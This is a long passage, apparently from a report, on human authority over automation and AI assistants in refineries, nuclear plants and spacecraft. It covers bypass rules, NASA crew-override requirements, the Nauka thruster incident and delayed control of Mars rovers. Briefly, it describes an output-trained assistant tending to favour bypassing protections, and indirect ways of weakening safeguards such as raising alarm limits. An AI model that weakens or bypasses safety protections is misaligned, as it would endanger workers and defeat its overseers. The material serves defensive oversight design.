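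These rules are written for employees, so none of them gives an AI system the right to order a shutdown. A refinery could still let its assistant recommend one, and it would make sense to record every recommendation with the operator's answer. Whether the assistant should be able to start the shutdown itself is harder to decide. It might detect a failing tube before anyone else does, and the operator might be busy. But a mistaken shutdown is also dangerous, and a refinery would soon withdraw this permission if the assistant kept stopping the furnace without good reason. If engineers find that a pattern of readings reliably precedes a tube failure, they can add it to the safety instrumented system and test it there. Until then, the assistant should warn the operator and leave the decision to her.

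### Licensed operators at nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulation specifies in much more detail who may operate which equipment. Under the conditions that apply to every US power-reactor licence, reproduced in eCFR, only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate the controls, with an exception mainly for trainees. One of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Anyone operating other equipment that could change the reactor's power needs the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls. The company must designate senior operators to direct the others, and a plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

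These rules don't fit AI systems well. The operator-licensing rules in eCFR require "a person" to hold a licence before acting as an operator. An AI system cannot get one, so it could not move a control rod if doing so by software counted as manipulating the controls. Conventional automatic systems already move control rods at some reactors while licensed operators watch, and regulators treat these systems as equipment. An AI system would probably need approval as equipment too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, would then have to decide whether it can assess software that learned its behaviour from data as thoroughly as it assesses a controller with a fixed equation.

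An AI system that adjusted other equipment, such as the pumps that supply water to the steam generators, would need the operator's consent. If it made an adjustment every few minutes, the operator could hardly consider each one, but she could consent at the start of the shift to any adjustment within a set range. The condition does not specify whether consent given in advance is enough. Such consent is also weaker than consent to each adjustment, because she may not know about a particular adjustment until its effect appears on her screen.

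Newer rules relax this requirement. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* reports that the NRC published them on 30 March 2026. At plants licensed under them, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows only an operator to manipulate the controls, but other equipment that affects power may run without the operator's consent as long as a licensed person is monitoring the plant.

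The new rules also mention automation in a provision on load following, which means changing a reactor's output to match demand on the grid. A plant may do this if the operator, an automatic protection system or "an automated control system" can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety. The monitoring requirement for other equipment does not apply during load following. An AI system could perhaps qualify as the automated control system if it met the NRC's other requirements. It could then refuse a demand for power from the grid, but the provision gives it no authority to refuse an instruction from the operator.

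In an emergency, licence conditions written years earlier might forbid the one action that would protect the public. The NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* records that the commissioners voted 5–0 in the early 1980s to publish a proposal to let companies depart from their licences when safety immediately required it. One commissioner added that the NRC should weigh the circumstances carefully before penalizing anyone who did so. Without that assurance, operators might hesitate to depart from their licences.

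The rule that followed requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve a departure from the plant's licence. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that someone with greater authority may also decide. The plant therefore does not have to find an executive first. The 2026 rules keep this arrangement. Under both the old and the new rules, a company may depart from its licence only when no adequate action that the licence permits is immediately apparent. An AI system could search the licence for a permitted alternative, but the senior operator would have to approve a departure before anyone acted on it.

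The NRC is also proposing a broad rewrite of its older plant licensing rules, so some of these details may change.

### Bypassing a protection

A bypass disables one of a plant's protections while the plant keeps running. Ordinary reasons for a bypass include testing and start-up. A technician testing a shutdown sensor on a hot furnace would trip the furnace unless somebody first disconnected the sensor from the shutdown logic. Some protections also have to be off during start-up. For example, a protection that stops a pump when the flow is low would stop it during every start, because the flow is always low then.

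The added risk can be large. Suppose three thermometers guard the furnace and the safety system shuts off the fuel when any two read too high. Suppose also that each has a 2 percent chance of having failed unnoticed, independently of the others. The protection fails if at least two thermometers have failed:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 1 chance in 850. Now a technician bypasses one thermometer and the logic still needs two high readings. Both of the remaining thermometers have to work, so the chance of failure is

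1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04

or about 1 in 25, more than thirty times as high. Engineers could instead set the logic to trip on one high reading during the bypass. This would be safer against overheating, but one faulty thermometer could then shut down the furnace for nothing.

The process-safety rules cover the conditions for a bypass in more detail than who must sign it. OSHA requires employers to inspect and maintain emergency shutdown systems, alarms and interlocks. Employers must repair a defective one before further use, or in a safe and timely manner while taking the steps necessary to keep the operation safe. For example, a refinery might assign someone to watch a second thermometer until a technician replaces the first. California's refinery rule requires employers to document the technical basis, the safety effects, the duration and the necessary authorization before they change process technology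 or equipment. This rule would often cover a bypass for repairs, while a standing procedure might cover a short one for testing.

Many plants let a shift supervisor approve a bypass for a few hours and require an engineer or manager to approve anything longer. A key or password keeps other people from setting a bypass, and a light or message in the control room shows when one is active. OSHA requires a record of each equipment test with the date, the name of the person who did it, the equipment's serial number, and the result. A useful bypass record would add the reason, the substitute protection, the time the bypass expires, and the name of whoever checked that the original protection was working again.

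An AI assistant could reasonably request a bypass. For example, it might notice that one thermometer has drifted from the other two and draft the form for a technician to take that thermometer out of service. The supervisor would need to see the readings behind the request, because the two thermometers that agree could be the faulty ones. She should also know what the developer trained the assistant to achieve. If it was trained to increase the furnace's output, it will tend to judge a protection that often interrupts production as faulty, and its requests may favor bypassing such protections without anyone intending this.

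The assistant should not be able to perform the bypass. The safety system exists to catch mistakes by whatever is controlling the furnace. If the assistant could control the furnace and also bypass the safety system, a single false reading might lead it to overheat the tubes and disable the protection. People may forget to remove a bypass after an hour, but a timer in the safety system can remove it without giving the assistant any access. The assistant's permissions should also exclude indirect ways to weaken a protection, such as raising an alarm limit or replacing a live reading with an estimated one.

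Sometimes it is safer to let a plant run outside its rules for a while. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases in which strict compliance would force a reactor to shut down or reduce power with no benefit to safety. The NRC can then choose temporarily not to enforce the requirement. A reactor operator who disagrees with a limit can therefore take the disagreement to the NRC, whose decision-makers do not gain from keeping the reactor running.

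### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, concluded that the disaster probably began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve. There was paperwork for the maintenance job, but the information did not reach the night shift at the handover.

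A second protection was unavailable. The platform's staff had switched the fire pumps to manual control because divers were working in the sea, and a pump that started automatically might have sucked a diver towards its intake. After the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. The bypass had a real purpose, but it applied whenever divers were in the water, even when they were nowhere near the intakes.

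Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline system as Piper Alpha. Their managers could see or hear that Piper was in serious trouble, yet both kept producing oil after the first explosion, Claymore for about an hour. The inquiry criticized the delay because continued pumping kept the shared line under pressure and probably helped feed the fire. Each manager had the authority to shut down his own platform, but a shutdown would have been expensive, and they were reluctant to order one with incomplete information about an emergency on another platform. Piper's manager, who died that night, could not make the decision for them.

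Agreeing on the trigger beforehand would have helped, for example with a rule that any platform stops exporting when it loses contact with a burning neighbour. Connected units in a refinery also need such rules. If separate AI systems run them, the upstream system may keep sending oil to a burning furnace at full rate because it has received no information about the fire.

On Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew was unsure who was in command. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig had an emergency disconnect sequence, meant to seal the well and release the rig so that it could move away. The US Coast Guard's investigation found that command was split between the offshore installation manager, who was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain, who was in charge when it was under way or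 in an emergency. A clerical error in the rig's classification had allowed this.

Command should have passed to the captain when the rig exploded, but it did not pass immediately, and the captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect. The supervisor responsible for the seabed equipment testified that he pressed the disconnect button without waiting for the captain to agree. The rig stayed connected, probably because the explosions had already damaged the lines that carried the disconnect command to the seabed.

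The confusion over command may therefore not have changed the outcome. A disconnect would have been more likely to work a few minutes earlier, when drilling mud was already pouring onto the rig floor but the lines were intact. By the time anyone could be certain that there was an emergency, and that the captain was therefore in charge, the button had probably stopped working. An operator at a plant that lets her overrule an AI system only "in an emergency" could also act too late, because she would first have to establish that there was one.

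OSHA's process-safety rule would not have settled who was in command on the rig, since it excludes oil and gas well drilling.

### When the regulator can stop a plant

Regulators usually act more slowly than anyone in the control room, and their powers vary a good deal. Perez compares several of them. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, but can warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can itself issue an order lasting up to 60 days when going to court first is not practicable. The European Union's Seveso Directive, which covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, goes further by requiring national authorities to prohibit a site from operating if its measures for preventing major accidents are seriously deficient.

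The NRC exercises its power through a plant's licence, which it can modify, suspend or revoke. If it finds a plant's emergency preparations inadequate and the company fails to correct them within four months, the commissioners decide whether the reactor should shut down. They must consider whether the deficiencies matter at that plant and whether the company has taken adequate temporary measures. In a war or national emergency declared by Congress, the government can also suspend the licence and take control of the facility.

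A regulator may also have to defend its order in court. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another order that had the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the ruling because his injunction had covered only the first order.

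That objection could come up again if a regulator tried to stop every plant using the same AI model after an accident at one. The refinery could argue that its assistant only gives advice, or that its furnace has protections the other plant lacked. The regulator would need to know which version each plant was running and what the system could control there, and would probably have to get most of that information from the plants and their vendors.

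## Crew, mission control and automation on crewed spacecraft

A refinery can leave a faulty furnace off until somebody finds the fault, but a crewed spacecraft has to keep supplying air and power for the whole mission because the crew cannot leave. Software runs much of the air and power equipment, partly because some of it must react faster than a person can. NASA therefore had to decide, long before anyone put an AI assistant in orbit, when astronauts may overrule the software and when mission control may overrule the astronauts.

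### What the crew can take over

*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA-STD-8719.29; NASA, 2023) contains NASA's main rules on the control of crewed spacecraft. It requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. A catastrophe means a death or permanent disability on board, or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could cause either. An abort means bringing the crew back to Earth early because they might not survive otherwise.

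The crew does not need a switch for every part. In NASA's example, an astronaut probably could not work the individual valves that meter an engine's propellant but could use a throttle that moves several valves together. By the same reasoning, if an AI assistant ran the cabin's air supply, the crew would have a control for the oxygen level and the software would handle the individual valves.

The crew must also be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. NASA's examples are software that starts an abort, reconfigures the spacecraft's equipment or switches the spacecraft to another mode. The rule would presumably cover an AI assistant that could do any of these things, but would hardly be needed for one that only gave advice, since the crew could ignore it.

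The exception exists because handing over control can be dangerous. Suppose software is controlling a lander's engine just above the surface of the Moon, and the pilot would need four seconds to find the right thrust. If the software disengaged at once, the lander could hit the ground before she had control. Designers can sometimes solve this with a smoother handover, as they do with a furnace valve. When they cannot, the rule lets them withhold the override.

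The managers of each spacecraft programme and NASA's Technical Authorities, not the crew, decide how to apply the rule and when the exception applies. The Technical Authorities oversee safety, engineering and crew health, and are funded separately from the programme. The two groups record their decision in the spacecraft's certification plan. If they make the exception too broad, an astronaut who discovers this in flight may have no switch to override the automation.

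A third rule requires that the crew be able to steer by hand, except during the climb through the atmosphere. For roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), the rocket has to keep very close to a planned path and angle to stay within its structural and temperature limits, and the crew can usually get those limits only from the guidance software. NASA reasons that a pilot who can only copy what the guidance shows gains nothing by steering. The rule also does not apply when the spacecraft cannot be steered, for example under parachutes.

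For the rest of the flight, the crew must be able to bypass the automated guidance and choose any path the spacecraft can fly. Choosing from a menu of options generated by the guidance software does not count as manual control. An AI assistant that calculated three safe landing sites and let the pilot choose only among them would not meet this rule. NASA considers an independent flight control system the most robust solution because it also protects the crew if the normal one breaks down.

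Manual control has to be good enough to use. The crew needs displays, instruments or windows that show what the spacecraft is doing, and its handling must earn a rating from test pilots in the best band of the Cooper-Harper scale. Military aircraft usually have to meet the same standard. NASA accepts a lower rating after certain failures or in flight conditions difficult in any vehicle.

The spacecraft must also survive at least one mistaken action by anyone who commands it, including people in the control centre, even when one of its systems has already failed. This rule would also apply to a button for disabling an AI assistant. If the assistant was running the air supply and somebody pressed the button by accident, fallback control would need to take over without waiting for the crew to notice.

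### Who can start or stop an abort

During launch, the software must monitor the rocket and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, since there may be no time to ask anyone. The crew and ground control must each be able to start an abort as well, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

More people can start an abort than can stop one. The override rule lets the crew stop an automatic abort, again unless taking manual control would be catastrophic. Ground control might also be able to prevent one, since NASA requires that the spacecraft can be controlled remotely where this would avoid an abort. But the standard has no rule for who prevails if the crew wants to continue and the ground wants to abort. In practice, a ground controller can send the abort command without the crew's agreement.

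Safety staff on the ground can destroy a rocket that veers off course and threatens people below, and the crew has no say in the decision. On a crewed rocket with a destruct system, the destruct command must start the abort automatically and leave enough time for the crew's capsule to get away.

### How the rules reached their present form

These requirements moved unchanged from an older NASA document to the 2023 standard, so their history is mostly that of the older document. NASA's historical review of its human-rating rules describes manual control during launch as hotly debated. The wording has changed several times.

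| Year | When the crew must be able to fly by hand |
|---|---|
| 1998 | In all phases of flight |
| 2003 | During ascent, where structural, thermal and performance margins allow |
| 2005 | In all phases, when a person can stay within those margins without causing death or permanent disability |
| 2008 | In all phases, except the part of the ascent through the atmosphere where structural and thermal margins cancel the benefit |
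| 2023 | As in 2008 |

The 2005 wording could have let a designer omit manual control in any phase that a person could not fly safely. Since 2008 the written exception has covered only part of the ascent. It also no longer mentions performance margins, such as spare propellant.

Astronauts could steer both the Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle by hand on the way to orbit, but no crew ever did so in flight. On the Shuttle, a flight rule prohibited manual steering during the first 90 seconds, so the pilots had a working control that they had no authority to use then.

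NASA has also relaxed its rules on backup software. The Shuttle's designers worried that one programming error could stop all four of its main flight computers, so they added a fifth with independently written software for launch and re-entry. The crew could choose which software flew the vehicle. In 2003 NASA required independent backup software for those phases, but in 2005 it accepted other methods. Since 2008 it has required only some way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously.

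The engineers designing Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, decided they needed a separate backup system with different hardware and software. The backup was meant to get the crew through a crisis while they recovered the main software, so it did not have to do everything the main software did. The engineers also planned manual controls for air, communications and essential power that would work without any computer. The same approach would suit an AI assistant, since a second copy of the model would probably repeat the first copy's mistakes.

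NASA acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. Proving this is at least as difficult for a model that learned its behaviour from data. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, part of its handbook for software engineers, lists crew override among 14 human-rating rules that apply to software, so software developers cannot leave the override to the cockpit's designers.

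*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), the latest set of rules for missions beyond Earth orbit, keeps the override and its exception for launch, but moves the exception from the manual-control rule into an explanatory note. It also adds a requirement that a spacecraft leaving the Moon's surface be able to finish its ascent without help from the crew or from Earth, because acceleration may briefly incapacitate the astronauts or the radio link may fail. The crew may still override the ascent and steer by hand.

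NASA defines "autonomous" as able to operate without Earth, so a spacecraft can be called autonomous even when its crew makes every decision. But under NASA's handbook guidance, functions that keep people alive should also run without the crew, in case the astronauts are absent or incapacitated.

### The flight director and the commander

Someone who is able to take control may not have the authority to decide to do so. On the International Space Station, a flight director on the ground is in charge of operations at all times. The station commander is the highest authority among the people on board but works under the flight director. The partner agencies agreed on this in a crew code of conduct, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Space Flight* rules.

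The commander runs activities on board according to the flight director's instructions and the flight rules. She can change the crew's daily routine on her own authority to deal with a contingency, protect people or equipment, or carry out a critical flight operation. Her authority covers all the equipment on the station, but she must keep the flight director informed. The flight director decides anything outside her authority.

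The code is stricter about changes to equipment. Crew members need the flight director's authorization to alter or remove any station property, unless the immediate safety of the crew or the station requires it. If an AI assistant on the station gave an astronaut a doubtful instruction for repairing a pump, she could disregard it, at least until she had checked with the ground. She would probably need the flight director's permission to rewrite the assistant's own instructions. If the assistant was about to open a valve and vent air into space, she could disable it immediately.

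It is unclear whether a crew member may switch off an assistant that is merely annoying or often wrong. The code does not mention AI, and switching off a device may not count as altering it. The question matters because anyone NASA sends to the station can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year for wilfully violating the code. A flight rule stating that any crew member may switch the assistant off would settle the question.

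Flight rules are decisions that the agencies make before a mission to reduce discussion during it. They also define the station commander's authority relative to that of a visiting spacecraft's commander. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006) has signature blocks for officials from NASA, the Russian company Energia and the Canadian station programme. The 2007 edition refers to separate volumes for the Shuttle, the station, joint operations between the two, and Russian spacecraft visiting the station. An AI assistant that worked with both Russian and American equipment might therefore need entries in more than one volume.

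The partners have their own control centres. A NASA presentation describes Japanese, European and Russian flight directors sharing a voice channel with Houston, where the flight director has "unambiguous final authority" and is the only person who can approve timeline changes. Van Cise, a NASA flight director, describes a team of controllers who each manage one subsystem while the flight director makes the real-time decisions. If an assistant that controlled the station's cooling developed a fault, the controller responsible for cooling would probably report it to the flight director.

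This arrangement gives Houston the final decision in a joint operation, but the necessary command may still have to come from another country's control centre. It also does not settle which state is legally responsible if something goes wrong.

### The Nauka thruster firing

The Russian laboratory module Nauka flew to the station without a crew and docked on 29 July 2021. NASA (2021) puts the docking at 9:29 am Eastern time. At 12:45 pm, 3 hours and 16 minutes later, flight controllers noticed that Nauka's thrusters were firing and turning the station out of position. Odyssey (2021), a contractor with staff on duty in Houston that day, gives the interval as 2 hours and 16 minutes, perhaps because someone subtracted an Eastern time from a Houston time.

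Nobody had commanded the module to move the station. In a statement published by SpaceNews, Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the station's Russian segment, blamed a short-term software failure.

The first task was to regain control of the station. According to Odyssey, one of its engineers, serving as the officer responsible for the station's orientation, confirmed and reported the loss of control. The Houston team then reconfigured the station to use the Russian service module. RFE/RL's *Russian Module's Engines Fire Unexpectedly After Docking With ISS* reports, citing NASA, that full control returned when another module fired its engines.

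*Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire*, a Space.com report, describes how Russian controllers disabled Nauka's thrusters once the station was back in position, to prevent another firing. Their command took effect as the station flew over command stations in Russia. This suggests that they needed a direct radio link to the module and had to wait for the station to come within range. It is uncertain whether the crew or Houston could have sent the command instead.

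The seven people on board closed the station's protective shutters but could open them to look at the module and describe what they saw. The known steps that restored control came from the ground. According to Snopes' *Yes, The International Space Station Was Briefly Thrown Out of Control* (2021), NASA said that day that the crew had never been in any danger. The agency nevertheless postponed the next day's launch of an uncrewed Boeing capsule to the station while the investigation continued, according to SpaceNews' *Station loses attitude control after Nauka docking, Starliner launch delayed*.

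In the terms used for AI assistants, the controllers overrode Nauka before they could disable it. They could override it because the station had other thrusters that did not depend on Nauka's software. An operating organisation that connects a vendor's AI system to its equipment may likewise have to rely on its own controls until the vendor responds.

NASA's human-rating rules already require that a crew be able to command an approaching uncrewed spacecraft to hold, continue or back away. Bayt's 2024 rules extend the crew's control past docking, until the spacecraft is fully integrated and its guidance and control systems are safe or no longer in free-flight mode. The 2024 rules apply to missions beyond low Earth orbit, not to the station, but a similar rule there would have covered the Nauka incident, because the module's thrusters fired while the agencies were still integrating it.

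### Flying Orion by hand on Artemis II

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The flight plan left most of the flying to Orion's software, including the main engine firings, with mission control monitoring from Earth. It also called for the crew to test steering Orion by hand early in the flight, near the rocket's spent upper stage, which stood in for the spacecraft that later crews will have to dock with.

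Manual piloting in this plan was therefore prepared in advance, with a set start and end. Such a test can show whether the capsule handles as it did in the simulator. Engineers learn much less from it about an unplanned takeover, when the crew has to work out what the software is doing wrong before taking the controls. The first long run of the AI system at the Yokkaichi chemical plant also provided little evidence about unplanned takeovers, because no operator took over.

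Orion still falls under the older NASA document from which the 2023 standard copied its rules, so its crew has the same rights to override the software and fly by hand. Authority on board Orion differs from authority on the station. Under *14 C.F.R. § 1214.700*, the commander of a NASA mission may take whatever action she judges reasonable and necessary to protect the people and equipment on board. The provision excludes station missions and commercially licensed flights, but appears to cover Artemis II.

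A pilot returning from space may have sound judgement but a body that is not ready to carry it out. McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*, consider crew override critical when a landing goes wrong. But they point out that the body's adaptation to weightlessness can be a handicap when gravity returns, just when a pilot may have to take over. If responsibility should not exceed ability, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue, a pilot who lands badly after days in weightlessness should not bear the same blame as one who took over fully rested on Earth.

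### Assistants built for crews

The AI assistants that astronauts have tried so far have had very little control over spacecraft. CIMON, a floating ball with a face on its screen, arrived at the International Space Station in 2018. Airbus built it for the German space agency, and IBM supplied the language software. It could move around the cabin using small fans, film an experiment and read out instructions, but it could not operate the station's systems. Its language software ran on computers on Earth, so the developers could change its answers without the crew doing anything.

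Daphne-AT, an experimental AI assistant from Texas A&M University, helps astronauts deal with faults in equipment such as life support. It compares sensor readings with known problems, suggests likely causes and finds the relevant repair procedure. The astronaut decides whether to follow the procedure and does the repair. In experiments on the ground, the researchers control the software, and a participant can override its suggestion by choosing another diagnosis.

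Language models have mostly had the same advisory role. In 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta put a version of Meta's Llama model on a computer aboard the station to help astronauts search technical documents. Google and NASA have tested a medical assistant on the ground for crews who cannot quickly reach a doctor. A model stored on board keeps working when the link to Earth drops. The crew could stop using it at any time, but to replace it, people on the ground would normally have to prepare and send a new version after any software review the agency requires.

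Voice control can give an assistant some power to act. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, Orion carried a version of Amazon's Alexa that could answer questions about the flight and adjust the cabin lights. People in Houston spoke to it over the radio link. A misheard request about the lights is harmless, but a habitat that accepted spoken commands for its air valves would need a manual control that did not depend on speech recognition, and NASA's override rule would probably require one.

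The station's crew code gives astronauts another way to stop using an assistant. If the agencies test the assistant as research on human subjects, each astronaut must consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or facing discipline. The flight director, the commander and the crew's doctor can each end the research if it would endanger a crew member or threaten the mission. The right to withdraw applies only to the experiment, so an astronaut would lose it if the assistant later became ordinary station equipment.

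The code also limits who may read an assistant's stored memory. It treats crew members' medical information as private, even when it comes from a conversation, and requires secure transmission to the ground. A developer checking the assistant's logs to see why it gave bad advice might therefore have to get the astronaut's consent or exclude the conversations that would explain it.

### What astronauts want from automation

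NASA's Crew Office, which represents the astronauts, has influenced the human-rating rules before. The 2003 version required that no two human errors, including failures to act, could kill or permanently disable anyone. According to NASA's historical review, the Crew Office objected that some of the space station's protections based on this principle were overbearing and did little for safety. It argued that accidental actions were the bigger problem, and that guarding against every other error made a system more complicated and therefore prone to new errors. In 2005 NASA narrowed the rule to accidental actions.

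A survey could ask astronauts how much an AI assistant should be allowed to do, but there are so few astronauts that the result might settle little. To take an invented case, suppose 25 out of 123 astronauts replied and none of them favoured full autonomy. Even a random sample of that size could miss some support. If 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, the chance that the sample would include none of them is

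C(111, 25) / C(123, 25) ≈ 0.06

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Such a result would therefore be compatible with about one astronaut in ten favouring full autonomy. The actual uncertainty would be greater, because people who chose to answer might have stronger views about automation than those who did not.

The answers would also depend on what respondents understood by full autonomy. An astronaut might welcome a spacecraft that can operate without help from Earth but still object if it could also operate without her. Astronauts who all rejected full autonomy could still disagree about giving an assistant lesser powers, such as changing the cabin temperature without asking or starting a repair while the crew is asleep.

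## Authority when a spacecraft cannot wait for Earth

Astronauts who distrust their spacecraft's software can take over from it. A Mars rover has no crew, and the people entitled to overrule it are so far away that their command may arrive after the damage is done. Mission control still has the authority to intervene but cannot use it for long periods, so it has to decide beforehand what the spacecraft may do by itself.

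### Too far away to intervene

A radio signal from Earth reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds. It takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, according to *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, a NASA study by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, gives a range of about 3 to 22 minutes. Sending a question and receiving the answer takes twice as long.

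The time test for overriding a furnace assistant also applies to a rover, but on Mars detection and action each include a signal's journey between the planets. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* recalls that in 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again. Suppose its successor Perseverance is heading for similar sand 10 metres away. On 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the rover and runs it for NASA.) At that average speed, 1.64 metres a minute, it would reach the sand in about 6 minutes. Anthropic puts the signal time at about 20 minutes, so if the team on Earth needed 5 minutes to decide, stopping the rover would take

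20 + 5 + 20 = 45 minutes

Mission control would fail this test even with Mars at its closest, because sending a picture to Earth and a stop command back would alone take 8 minutes. The table shows how far a rover would travel at the same speed between sending the picture and receiving the command, if the team decided instantly.

| Location of the rover | Signal time, one way | Both signals | Distance driven meanwhile |
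|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 7 centimetres |
| Mars at its closest | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 13 metres |
| Mars in December 2025 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 66 metres |
| Mars at its farthest | 24 minutes | 48 minutes | 79 metres |

These figures are a best case for mission control, based on someone watching live pictures throughout the drive. In practice, the team sends a plan and sees the results later.

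A spacecraft can also be close to Earth and out of contact. On 6 April 2026 the Artemis II crew passed behind the Moon, which blocked Orion's radio link for roughly 40 minutes. Houston could not have learned of a fault during that time until the link returned. Four days later, the electrically charged gas that surrounds a capsule during re-entry interrupted the link again. Orion had four people on board who could take over, but an uncrewed spacecraft would have had to rely on its software.

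Mission control can calculate when the Moon will block the signal, so it can postpone risky work or give instructions for the gap. Signals to Mars are always delayed, so mission control cannot plan around the delay in this way.

### Granting authority in advance

Eurasia Review argues that a spacecraft's authorization should be more precise than an instruction to continue unless someone objects. It should state where the spacecraft may go, which kinds of action it may take, which scientific goals come first, how much power or fuel it must keep in reserve, and which decisions need fresh approval. For one day's drive, a team might give a rover permission until 4 pm local time to travel to a certain ridge within a corridor 20 metres wide, steer around rocks and photograph anything unusual, as long as the battery stays above 40 percent.

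The rover has to enforce that expiry with its own clock, because a message withdrawing the permission could arrive too late or not at all. A permission that lasts a week may still be in force after the conditions that justified it, such as a healthy wheel, have changed, while one that lasts an hour may leave the rover parked for most of the day, waiting for Earth to renew it. Eurasia Review also points out that a rare geological event could be over before the next instruction arrives, so the team should authorize some kinds of initiative before it knows exactly what the rover will need them for.

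In the article's example, a rover loses track of its position. If it recovers a reliable position through checks the team has already approved, it can resume driving within its corridor, but it would need new approval to enter unassessed terrain or use its emergency reserve. Perseverance can now estimate its own position by comparing its pictures with maps made from orbit, so it does not have to wait for an answer from Earth. This ability does not authorize it to go anywhere new.

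Engineers also have to build the limits into the spacecraft. Advanced Space, which operates the small lunar orbiter CAPSTONE, describes an experiment in which an onboard neural network designed a manoeuvre and a separate safety check validated it. An earlier experiment had accidentally tested the software's response to an error. This is the company's own account, and two experiments are too few to show how often the check would catch a bad manoeuvre. But the arrangement resembles the limit check in a furnace controller, and it works without a radio link.

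### Safe mode

When a spacecraft has a problem it is not authorized to handle, it usually enters safe mode. It stops all but essential work, protects its power supply and temperature, and tries to stay in contact with Earth until people decide what to do next. Safe mode is the equivalent of fallback control in a plant, except that it preserves the spacecraft instead of continuing its work.

Designers often give this task to simpler equipment than the main flight computers. According to the California asteroid-mining company AstroForge, its spacecraft DeepSpace-2 has two microcontrollers, which are small, simple computers, to manage power, radios and temperature. They can also turn off the propulsion in an emergency. Two flight computers do more demanding work, such as recognizing an asteroid in camera images. If an AI system on the flight computers misbehaved, the microcontrollers could still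 turn off the propulsion.

Turning everything off is not always safe, however. A rover can stop and wait for a day, but a capsule falling through the atmosphere has to keep steering. A probe that shut down its engine halfway through braking into orbit might fly past Mars. Each phase of a flight therefore needs its own safe state, and the software has to identify the phase correctly to choose the right state.

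### When contact returns

The end of a blackout is also risky, because the first command waiting for the spacecraft may be out of date. Suppose a team sees a rover stopped in front of a rock and orders it to turn left and drive 5 metres. While the order is travelling, the rover drives around the rock, which it already has permission to do. If it then follows the order, it will turn left from the wrong place.

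The Bundle Protocol, a set of rules for sending data over slow and interrupted links, can discard expired messages. As Eurasia Review notes, the protocol cannot check whether a message that arrives in time still suits the spacecraft's situation. The team could attach a condition to the command, such as "only if the rover is still within half a metre of this position", and the rover could reject the command if the condition was false.

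Eurasia Review recommends a fuller reconciliation before consequential commands. The ground team and the spacecraft would establish which commands the spacecraft had carried out or rejected, which permissions had expired, which configuration was active, and whether any old instruction conflicted with something the spacecraft had since done. The spacecraft would also send back a record linking each of its own decisions to the rule, sensor readings and software version behind it. Without the software version, engineers might blame the current model for a decision made by the previous one.

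Reconciliation can be slow on Mars because each exchange with Earth can take up to 48 minutes. The team can skip one exchange if the spacecraft sends its full record as soon as the link opens, without waiting for a request.

### NASA's experiment with delayed conversations

A crew can make decisions that a rover cannot, but it may still depend on specialists on the ground. In May and June 2012, NASA tested how communication delay affects the way crews and the ground work together. Frank and colleagues put four-person crews in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat at Johnson Space Center in Houston and connected them to a control team with eight positions. Each commander was an astronaut who had flown in space, and the other crew members were experienced trainers and flight controllers.

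Each run lasted two hours and included 12 activities, such as filling a water tank and checking the outside of the habitat for meteor damage. Some runs had no planned faults. In others, the researchers made a valve stick open and later cut off a power converter, or had a crew member act out a medical emergency. The one-way delay was 1.2 or 5 seconds to represent the Moon, 50 seconds for an asteroid near Earth, or 300 seconds for Mars.

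The crews worked in two configurations. The first, called Baseline, resembled the International Space Station. Crew and ground could communicate only by voice, the procedures were static documents, and the warning system did little more than report out-of-range readings. The second, called Mitigation, added text messages, electronic procedures that the ground could follow step by step, and software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure for each. The software used an engineering model of the power system rather than learning from data, but it did the job that an AI assistant might do.

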